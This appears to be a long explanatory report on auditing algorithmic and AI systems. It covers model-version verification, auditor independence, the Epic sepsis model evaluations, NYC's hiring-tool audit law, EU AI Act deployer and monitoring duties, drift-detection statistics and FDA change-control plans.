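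One simple method is for the auditor to record the hash of the tested file, a short code calculated from its contents, and compare it with the hash of the file the company is about to release. Changing even one number in the model will almost certainly change the hash. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version by such a code, so Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the obstacle is not technical. A customer who sees only the model's answers still has to trust the host to run the file it names.

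A matching file is also not enough if the settings around it have changed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a record that links the approved version to a particular deployment and to that deployment's prompts, tools and safety filters. The record would also include who approved the release, on what conditions, and who can reverse it.

An auditor can use such a record to set release conditions, which limit what the company may do. The city's auditor could approve the licence score only for new applicants, with a given file and a cut-off of 80. If the vendor then lowered the cut-off to 70, or the city started scoring existing drivers, the approval would no longer apply. The auditor should also specify which changes need only a partial retest, because a vendor that has to repeat the whole audit after correcting a spelling mistake may stop reporting its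 changes.

Written conditions can also help outside testers. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for checking which model a coding service runs, found that existing tests either flag honest providers after permitted changes or miss models derived from the one claimed. Its method includes the permitted configurations in the provider's claim, then tests whether any of them could explain the service's answers. Without this list, a tester can only guess whether an unfamiliar answer comes from a new prompt or a different model.

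### Auditors who give advice

Suppose the city's auditor finds that the score disadvantages applicants from one poor district and advises the team to remove postcodes from the data. The team removes them, but the final test shows the same pattern because the model can still infer the district from applicants' previous employers. The auditor has to report that their own advice failed, and may be tempted to look less closely.

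Raji and colleagues' procedure is open to this objection because their auditors may write missing documents and help plan remedies. They concede that internal auditors share interests with the company and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Gomez and colleagues see a similar conflict when safety staff move into the audit team and review controls they recently helped design.

The usual response is to separate the roles. The auditor could report the pattern and leave the remedy to the engineers. If the engineers need help, the city could hire an adviser and have someone else run the final test, using criteria written before the results are known. Gomez and colleagues recommend a waiting period before staff audit their former work, and they want the head of internal audit to report to the board instead of to the managers whose product is being audited. Outside specialists could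 join the most sensitive audits.

Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough on its own to give outsiders credible assurance. They want auditing firms to keep audits strictly separate from consulting, and they want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Because there are few experts, they would let a recent employee contribute to an audit in a narrow technical role, but not lead it.

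A separate auditor may miss weak points that the adviser knows about after six months with the team. The adviser can pass on notes and test results, as long as the auditor is free to disregard them. If a small city can't pay for two people, the audit report should at least list the advice its author gave and the parts of the system that resulted from it.

Separating the roles also doesn't remove the financial pressure on an auditor whom the vendor chooses and pays. The city could reduce this pressure by choosing the final auditor itself and agreeing on the fee before testing starts.

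## Audits at deployment

Deploying the city's licence score adds real applicants, a chosen cut-off, a procedure for handling the scores, and clerks who follow or override them. Any of these can change who gets a licence, even if the model stays the same. The auditor therefore has to examine the system in use, and a finding about one buyer's use of a product may not hold for another's.

### The same tool at two hospitals

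Suppose a tool warns nurses when a patient may have a dangerous infection. It flags 80% of the patients who have the infection (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients, but the infection is five times as common in the first hospital.

| | First hospital (10% infected) | Second hospital (2% infected) |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients | 100 | 20 |
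| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |

In general, if p is the share of patients who have the condition,

share of correct alerts = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The vendor could truthfully quote 80% and 90% to both hospitals, but six out of seven alerts at the second would be false, because it has fewer infections and more uninfected patients who can trigger a false alarm.

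The second hospital could raise the score at which the tool gives an alert. Suppose the tool then caught only 50% of infected patients but cleared 98% of the others. About a third of its alerts would be correct, but it would miss 10 infections instead of 4. The vendor can't choose the cut-off for the hospital, because the right choice depends on how many nurses are on duty and how much harm a late diagnosis does. An auditor should find out who chose the cut-off and on what evidence.

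How nurses respond to the alerts also matters. Suppose they dismiss half of the 114 alerts. If they dismiss only false ones, they still reach all 16 patients. If they are tired of false alarms and dismiss alerts at random, they miss about 8 of the 16. The override rate is 50% either way, so an auditor can't distinguish good judgement from fatigue by that rate alone. The auditor also has to find out which of the patients behind the dismissed alerts were infected.

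### The Epic sepsis model in 2021

Hundreds of US hospitals had already deployed a tool of this kind when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in 2021. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, had built the tool to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

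The researchers looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan's own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%.

Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but they made up only 7% of all sepsis cases.

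Much of the gap in AUC arose because Epic and the University of Michigan researchers defined success differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising what doctors already suspect. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition less useful to hospitals, but did not consider its analysis wrong.

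The study is therefore good evidence that the developer's figures did not reflect how useful the tool was at Michigan, but it can't show how much of the drop came from moving the model to a new hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from tests elsewhere that range from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

### The second version at four health systems

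In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that uses a more flexible model, a clinical definition of sepsis and data from each customer's patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, using scores that the model produced during real care. To compare the sites, they set each site's cut-off so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

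| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off needed to catch 60% (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Non-cases cleared | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a larger share of alerts was correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The cut-offs varied even more between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, possibly far fewer.

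Each site had tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on, so these figures show how much results vary between sites, but not how an unchanged model performs when it moves. The old version gives a better idea of that because it uses the same fixed weights everywhere, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The four sites kept it running in the background, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version performed better at every site on every measure, but by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one as of August 2025, and 95 used the new one.

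Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, are close to what Wong and colleagues found. Even so, a hospital could not have relied on them to predict how many false alarms its staff would get. That number also depends on how one counts alerts. The table counts one per hospital visit, but if staff had responded every time a score passed the cut-off, they would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

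The 60% figure also depends on exclusions that favor the model. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. This exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

The test may also overstate the model's accuracy, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed since the new version went live, which makes a large effect unlikely. Running both versions without showing anyone the scores would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. A hospital that does not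 yet have such a tool can still test one this way. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

### When the employer decides whether the law applies

Hospitals eventually learn, at least roughly, which patients had sepsis, so they can test a sepsis model without relying on its vendor's claims. Hiring tools in New York are harder for outsiders to check. Local Law 144 covers a score only if the employer gives it enough weight, so two employers could use the same model and have different legal duties. Only the employer knows how much weight it gives the score, so outsiders can't tell which employers need an audit.

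For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking for a bias audit and the notice that tells applicants about the tool. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

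These numbers don't prove that any employer broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might give its score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also have broken the law by skipping the audit or hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. The share of covered employers that published an audit would be 100% if only 18 of the 391 used a covered tool, but 10% if 180 did.

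The researchers wrote to the employers, and 26 replied, 23 of whom said the law did not apply to them. One of the others used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of, say, warehouse staff. But later counts were also low. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

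The published audits are probably not typical either. Of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell sample, only nine were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the study began. Employers have a reason to take such audits down, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help an applicant sue. The law's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a federal discrimination case could cost much more.

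Suppose 100 covered tools have good ratios and 100 have bad ones. If employers publish audits of 40 tools in the first group and one in the second, about 98% of the published audits will show good ratios, although half of the tools have bad ones.

### What the auditors said

Interviews with people who work on these audits support this suspicion. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) spoke to 16 practitioners and experts between July and December 2023. *Null Compliance* reports that, in the interviewees' experience, many and perhaps most hiring tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several interviewees also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

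Many interviewees blamed the law's definition of a covered tool, which one said "creates huge loopholes". Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the test of whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as industry groups wanted.

The auditors also had trouble getting data. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records. Auditors described non-disclosure agreements that blocked access, and one auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit needed. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and took this as proof that their tool could not be biased. One client with no data on gender assumed a 50/50 split.

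Even with good records, the auditor has a lot of freedom in choosing which data to use. One interviewee said of a client's dataset that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though they would not do so. Cen and Alur note that the rules let an audit leave out particular periods as long as the report discloses this. A reader who doesn't have the full dataset can't tell how much the choice of data affected the results.

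Interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some gave clients advice on reducing bias, while others thought this incompatible with independence. Some early audits came from another department of the employer's company. Groves and colleagues invited 42 people, and some auditors with published reports declined, so the interviews can't show how common any of these practices are.

### The state audits the city

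In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP, the city department responsible, had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists problems with the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting.

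All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. Reviewers could therefore compare documents with the rules and find specific defects. We can infer little from their findings about employers that had published nothing, which may well be the bigger problem. In a newsletter reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller's office acknowledged that DCWP had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The 17 also remain potential violations because nobody has fully investigated them.

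DCWP relied mainly on complaints. Applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them are unlikely to complain, and those who tried might not have got through. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP also had an investigation workbook and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither in its reviews.

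The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since the city had hardly looked for such evidence. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or investigate all the potential violations in the comptroller's report. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells such audits, still expect stricter enforcement.

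DCWP has since become more aggressive overall. In November 2026, WilmerHale described increased funding and staffing under Sam Levine, a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission. It is unclear whether hiring tools will get much of this attention. The city has also passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study could show how many employers use such tools, a number researchers have lacked, but it would not by itself bring more employers under the law.

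*Null Compliance* recommends basing the duty to audit on a tool's purpose, regardless of how much weight an employer claims to give the tool, and collecting all audits in one public place. An inspector could then ask for the audit of every tool that ranks applicants, and a missing audit would be a violation.

### What EU deployers must check

The EU AI Act comes closer to this, because its high-risk rules depend on a tool's intended purpose. Once those rules apply, Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to:

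- use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works
- assign oversight to people who have the training, authority and support to do it
- make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose
- keep the logs they control for at least six months
- report serious incidents, and stop using the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk
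- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they first use a system. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most of the listed uses. It also covers anyone who uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city that ranks job applicants with AI would therefore need an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same software would not. A public hospital would not need one for a sepsis alert that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

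The deployer has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify the national regulator of the results, whereas New York employers don't have to send their audits to anyone.

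This assessment is closer to a plan than to an audit. The deployer writes it, no outsider has to check it, and the Act sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon the project. But an auditor can use it as a set of criteria. Suppose the city promises in its assessment that a recruiter will review every rejection, and the logs show that one recruiter confirmed 400 rejections in 20 minutes, or one every three seconds. The auditor can then report that the city isn't doing what it promised.

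The Act also lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case. This saves work when two towns use the same software in the same way, but the sepsis study is a reason for caution. Its four sites were all large US health systems using the same vendor, yet the share of alerts that were correct was twice as high at one as at another.

### What deployers need from the provider

A deployer can learn a lot from its own records, but some questions need answers from the provider.

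| Question | What the deployer can check alone | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Do its applicants resemble the people in the provider's tests? | The ages, languages and work histories of its own applicants | Who was in the training and test data |
| Is the cut-off sensible? | How many people pass at each score | Error rates at each score, and what counted as an error |
| Can staff oversee the system? | Their training, their time per case and which results they override | Known weaknesses, and what the score leaves out |
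| Has the system changed? | Whether a fixed set of test cases still gets the same scores | Version numbers and a description of each update |

The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it works for particular groups and give relevant information about the training data. The Act gives deployers no general right to the full technical documentation, so a buyer that wants more has to negotiate for it. The buyer should first ask for the definitions behind the accuracy figures. A hospital that had read only Epic's AUC for its original sepsis model would not have known that the test dated sepsis from when a doctor responded to it.

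If the provider won't answer, the deployer can run the system for a few months without showing staff its output, then compare that output with what happened. A hospital could learn most of what it needs this way, including how many alerts its nurses would get. An employer would learn less, because it still wouldn't know how the people it didn't hire would have performed.

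## Audits after deployment

A hospital that has tested an alert for a few months knows how well it worked during that time. If the laboratory later changes how it reports blood counts, the result may no longer hold, and a reader could not tell this from the test report.

### How a result goes out of date

The best-known cause is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in how they relate to outcomes. One event can cause both kinds of change. Suppose a hiring model has learned that applicants with well-written cover letters tend to do well in the job. Once most applicants use a language model to write their letters, almost every letter is well written, so the inputs have changed. A good letter is also no longer evidence of a careful writer, so its relationship to job performance has changed too. An auditor can detect the first change by reading the letters, but has to know how the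 people hired performed to detect the second.

People also adapt to the system. Fraudsters who learn that a bank flags transfers above £1,000 will send £990. Retraining doesn't always help, because the new data may depend on the old model's decisions. If a lender's model wrongly rejects everyone from one district, the lender gets no repayment records from there, so the next version has no data to correct the mistake.

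An audit result can also become outdated when somebody updates the model or finds a new use for it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose AI assistant. People in the personnel department start by using it to summarise CVs, and some go on to compare candidates with it, although nobody has changed the software or decided to use it for recruitment.

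| Cause | Systems most affected | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Predictive | The model relies on a statistical link found in past cases |
| People adapting | Predictive | Applicants and fraudsters gain from a better score |
| Model updates | Generative | A supplier can replace the model for all its customers at once |
| New uses | Generative | Users only have to type a different request |
| Wear and new surroundings | Embedded | Lenses get scratched, brakes wear down and factories rearrange their floors |

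These are only tendencies. For example, workers may adapt to an embedded system by reaching past a robot arm, and a hiring vendor may retrain its scoring model every month.

### How long a decline takes to detect

Suppose a model's accuracy was 90% when an auditor tested it and has since fallen to 87%. To detect this, the auditor compares a sample of cases from before the fall with one from after it. Each sample needs about

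n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With 0.90 and 0.87, n is about 1,770. These have to be labelled cases, meaning that somebody knows the right answer for each.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labelled cases needed in each period | Time needed at 200 cases a month |
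|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 1 month |
| 87% | 1,770 | 9 months |
| 89% | 14,750 | 6 years |

A site with 200 labelled cases a month would therefore notice a collapse quickly but need about nine months to confirm a three-point fall. If the original test was so large that the auditor can treat the 90% as exact, about 840 new cases are enough, and the site would collect those in a little over four months. But if the fall affects only a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, the site gets 20 relevant cases a month and needs more than seven years to confirm it.

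Delayed outcomes add to the wait. If a lender has to wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays, the outcomes of nine months of cases won't all be known until 21 months after the fall began. A lender that retrains every quarter will have replaced the model about seven times by then.

Missing outcomes can also make an audit's result wrong. Suppose a lender raises its cut-off during a recession and lends only to the safest applicants. The share of borrowers who repay may rise even while the model gets worse at ranking applicants, because the lender no longer sees whether the riskier ones would repay. An auditor should therefore check whether the cut-off changed before comparing two periods.

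Generative systems often produce outputs that no later event can prove right or wrong, such as a summary of an interview. Checking 1,770 summaries against their transcripts, at half an hour each, would take 885 hours, and the auditor would need a second batch for comparison. Users' ratings take less time to collect, but a user who hasn't read the transcript will probably give a fluent summary the top rating even if it leaves out the candidate's best job.

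Another language model could check the summaries, but Vadlamani and colleagues ask who would then audit the auditor. Also, if the supplier updates the checking model, its marks may change even though the summaries haven't. The auditor can guard against this by having the updated model re-mark some old summaries that people have already checked.

Embedded systems have an advantage in audits after deployment because their timing can be monitored without labelled data. If a packing robot's camera starts to take 0.25 seconds to detect people instead of 0.1, auditors can detect the slowdown from the machine's own clock on the first day. Missed detections are much harder to monitor, because there is no record of a person the camera misses unless another sensor detects them.

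### Reporting uncertainty instead of a pass

Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors make a statistical estimate of the risk that a system is breaking a requirement, such as a limit on unfairness, and update it for as long as the system is in use. Suppose a hospital requires an alert to be at least 85% accurate, and in one month the alert is right in 174 of 200 cases, or 87%. An ordinary audit report would record a pass, even though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 92%. An auditor with no other information would put the risk that the true accuracy is below 85% at about one in five.

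The second report is better because "one in five" might lead a hospital to collect another month of cases before relying on the alert at night, while "pass" gives it no reason to do anything. Readers could also see when an old result had become too uncertain to use.

When an audit's pass mark is based on risk rather than accuracy, someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. Vadlamani and colleagues would call an audit a success if the developer uses its results to produce a model that "passes the audit" or keeps the risk under control.

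The estimate also covers only the uncertainty that the auditor has modelled. The one-in-five figure allows for chance in which 200 cases were sampled, but not for wrong diagnoses in the records or for patients who left before anyone knew the outcome. Conformal fairness, one of the methods that Vadlamani and colleagues recommend, assumes that the audited cases are "exchangeable" with those used to calibrate the system, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. This assumption is weaker than those many statistical methods need, but drift can violate it.

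No estimate of uncertainty can settle which requirement to apply, either. Vadlamani and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica audited it from the outside in 2016 and found it biased against Black defendants, while its developer, Northpointe, argued that it was fair. They used different measures, which can disagree as in this made-up example:

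| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Later reoffended | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged people who did not reoffend | 20% | 20% |
| Share of non-reoffenders who were flagged | 20% | 5% |

The tool treats the groups alike by the first percentage, but by the second, someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in the other group. A million more cases would make both figures more precise but would not resolve the disagreement over which one to use. The auditor and whoever will rely on the result have to agree on the measure, preferably before either has seen the data.

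### Periodic, triggered and continuous audits

An auditor can return at fixed intervals, return when something changes, or monitor the system continuously. Suppose the hospital's alert drops from 90% to 87% accuracy in February because of the laboratory's new reports, a month after its annual audit. The next annual audit, in January, should find the drop. An audit triggered by software updates would never find it, because nobody updated the alert. Continuous monitoring with 200 labelled cases a month would probably find it in November, only two months before the annual audit. If accuracy had dropped to 80%, continuous monitoring would have found the drop by March, ten months before the annual audit.

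| Timing | What it catches well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | Slow decline, and problems nobody thought to measure before | Anything that starts and ends between audits |
| After a change | Faults in a new version, before many people use it | Drift, unannounced updates and changes not on the list of triggers |
| Continuous | Sudden failures in whatever the software measures | Whatever it doesn't measure, small groups and slow outcomes |

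Updates are easier to test than drift because the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same cases and look only at those where they disagree. This usually takes far fewer cases than comparing two separate periods. But the auditor has to know about the update, and somebody has to keep the old version.

A list of triggers should also include changes outside the audited system. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Two others use this estimate, one to suggest doses of anaesthetic and one to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. The other two systems now receive scores outside the range their makers tested, and the ward alarm may get worse although it has not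 itself changed. If the alarm's auditor has listed "any update to the surgical risk score" as a trigger, the hospital will know to test the alarm again.

Continuous monitoring has a statistical trap. If the hospital tests for a decline every month and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

even if nothing is wrong. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may ignore a real one. Vadlamani and colleagues point to newer statistical methods that limit the total chance of a false alarm however often one looks. In exchange, they generally need more cases to detect the same fall, so the nine months would become longer still.

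Lupo and colleagues argue for continuous assurance by analogy with cybersecurity, where companies moved from yearly checklists to software that constantly checks whether their defences are working. The analogy holds for an agent's permissions. Software can check every minute whether an agent can open the personnel mailbox, and each check gives a definite answer immediately. The analogy is much weaker for a hiring score, because no software can immediately check whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job.

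### When a provider's monitoring counts as an audit

Providers do most continuous monitoring themselves. Suppose the engineers who built a credit model also monitor its accuracy and have set an alarm for when it falls below 85%. When accuracy drops to 84%, they decide the alarm is too sensitive and lower the threshold to 80%. They may be right, but this is not an audit, because the people judging the model are responsible for it and can change the criterion after seeing the result.

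The same records can be evidence for an audit. Internal auditors who had no part in building or running the model are carrying out a first-party audit if they set the criterion beforehand, inspect the records every quarter and report a conclusion to the company's board. An outside auditor could do the same for a customer or a regulator.

Auditors can also audit the monitoring itself. Lupo and colleagues want companies to show that their controls are adequate, effective and sustainable, and an auditor can check each of these separately. To judge whether the credit model's alarm is adequate, the auditor asks whether accuracy is the right thing to measure, since accuracy could stay at 90% while errors shift from one group to another. To test whether the alarm is effective, the auditor can feed in cases with deliberately wrong scores and see whether it goes off. Whether it is sustainable depends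 partly on who will read the alerts after the engineer who set them up leaves.

### What the EU requires after release

Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, providers will have to monitor their systems for as long as the systems are in use. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, a provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data, which can come from deployers or other sources, and evaluate whether the system still complies with the AI Act. The monitoring is meant to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*.

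The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in its technical documentation. Lawmakers originally wanted the Commission to adopt a binding template. The European Union dropped this requirement in its July 2026 amendment, partly to let providers tailor their monitoring. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. As activeMind.legal's *Article 72* shows, makers of some regulated products can build the required elements into monitoring plans they already have, if this protects people equally well. Financial institutions that use AI for purposes such as credit scoring can do the same.

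The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, even if the system stays with its current deployer. The assessor may not have to repeat every test. Schnurr notes that the Act takes the concept of substantial modification from general EU product law, where the Commission's guide allows manufacturers to skip repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect.

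Schnurr applies the Act's definition of a substantial modification (an unforeseen change that affects compliance or the intended purpose) to the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. In the clearest case, the retailer starts using the tool to assess its own employees for promotion, feeds in their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification, but leaves open whether four smaller changes are. The answers below are one reasonable reading.

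| Change | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Arguably, because the vendor assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Probably not, if the vendor planned for this and the results stay within its limits |
| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the tool's settings | Probably not, if the vendor's assessment covered that range of settings |
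| The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool | Probably, if accuracy changes and the vendor did not plan for the replacement |

If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider and must carry out the new assessment. Schnurr observes that the Act doesn't seem to require the retailer to tell the original vendor. The vendor could keep monitoring a product that the retailer no longer uses in its original form.

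Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. A hiring-tool vendor that assesses its own conformity could write "periodic retraining to improve performance" and rely on that description for years. An auditor should look for limits in the description, such as the kinds of data the vendor may add and the lowest acceptable accuracy for each group.

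Small losses from updates can also add up. If each of ten updates lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, the total loss is five points. Confirming a single half-point loss by comparing two periods would take about 58,000 labelled cases from each period, so an auditor who compares each version only with the previous one may approve all ten. Comparing each version with the one that passed the original assessment avoids this, and takes little extra effort if the vendor has kept the original version.

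Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of whether small changes have added up to a substantial one, but worries about the cost and wants routine updates to stay outside the rules. Companies that would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. The worry is still reasonable, because a vendor that needs a new assessment for every correction will make fewer corrections. The Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

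### Systems sold before the rules apply

The European Union's high-risk rules will cover a system released before they start to apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment makes clear that this exemption applies to the type and model rather than to each copy. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a CV ranker on 1 December 2027, the day before the rules begin for listed uses, it can keep selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

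The exemption rewards vendors for leaving a system alone, which is the wrong incentive for a model that drifts. A CV ranker from 2027 may not recognise job titles that become common in 2030. A vendor that redesigns it to handle them takes on all the high-risk duties, which it could avoid by leaving the model alone. It is also unclear whether retraining the same model on newer CVs counts as a significant change to its design. The Act won't require anyone to check when an older system was last tested, or on whose applications, so an employer buying one should ask the vendor.

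### The FDA's change plans

In the United States, makers of medical devices can get approval for future changes before they make them. The FDA sets out how in its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it first issued in final form in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan together with its application to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

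1. A description of the modifications, which should be specific enough for the manufacturer to test each one.
2. A protocol for making them. It covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result against fixed acceptance criteria, and release the update and inform users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, both one by one and together.

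If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. The plan cannot cover a change that takes the device outside its intended use, and it doesn't cover unlisted changes or updates that fail the acceptance criteria. In these cases, the manufacturer has to determine under the ordinary rules whether the change needs a new application. A significant change to the plan itself, including its protocol, generally needs FDA review.

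The main difference from the EU's rules is that the FDA reviews every such plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. In the EU, a notified body may review planned changes to a medical device, but a vendor of CV-ranking software approves its own changes. The FDA's process applies only to medical devices, though an auditor could ask a vendor of hiring software for the same three parts.

### A retrained score and a replaced chatbot model

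Suppose a vendor sells a score that predicts dangerous infections in adults, and retrains it every three months on recent patients. The vendor's plan allows retraining on new data of the same kind. Each new version must catch at least 80% of infections, correctly rule out infection in at least 90% of other patients, and do no worse than the original for any age group. The vendor can release a version that meets these criteria in the United States under its FDA plan. In the EU, the change should not count as substantial because it was planned.

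If the vendor adds nurses' notes as an input, the update falls outside the plan in both the US and Europe, even if it makes the score more accurate. Using the score for children would change its intended use. The vendor cannot release a version that catches only 78% of infections, but the hospital then keeps the old version, whose detection rate may have fallen to 75% since its last test. The plan should therefore specify when the vendor must withdraw a version already in use, as well as when it may release a new one.

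Suppose a hospital's chatbot asks emergency patients about their symptoms and decides who needs a doctor first. It runs on a language model from an outside supplier, which replaces the model with a newer one. Emergency triage is on the EU's high-risk list, and in the United States the chatbot would probably be a medical device. The chatbot's developer could hardly have described the new model in advance, because it didn't know what the supplier would build. A plan to "adopt the supplier's next model" would probably be too vague for the FDA. In the EU, the replacement would probably count as a substantial modification if it affected the chatbot's accuracy or robustness.

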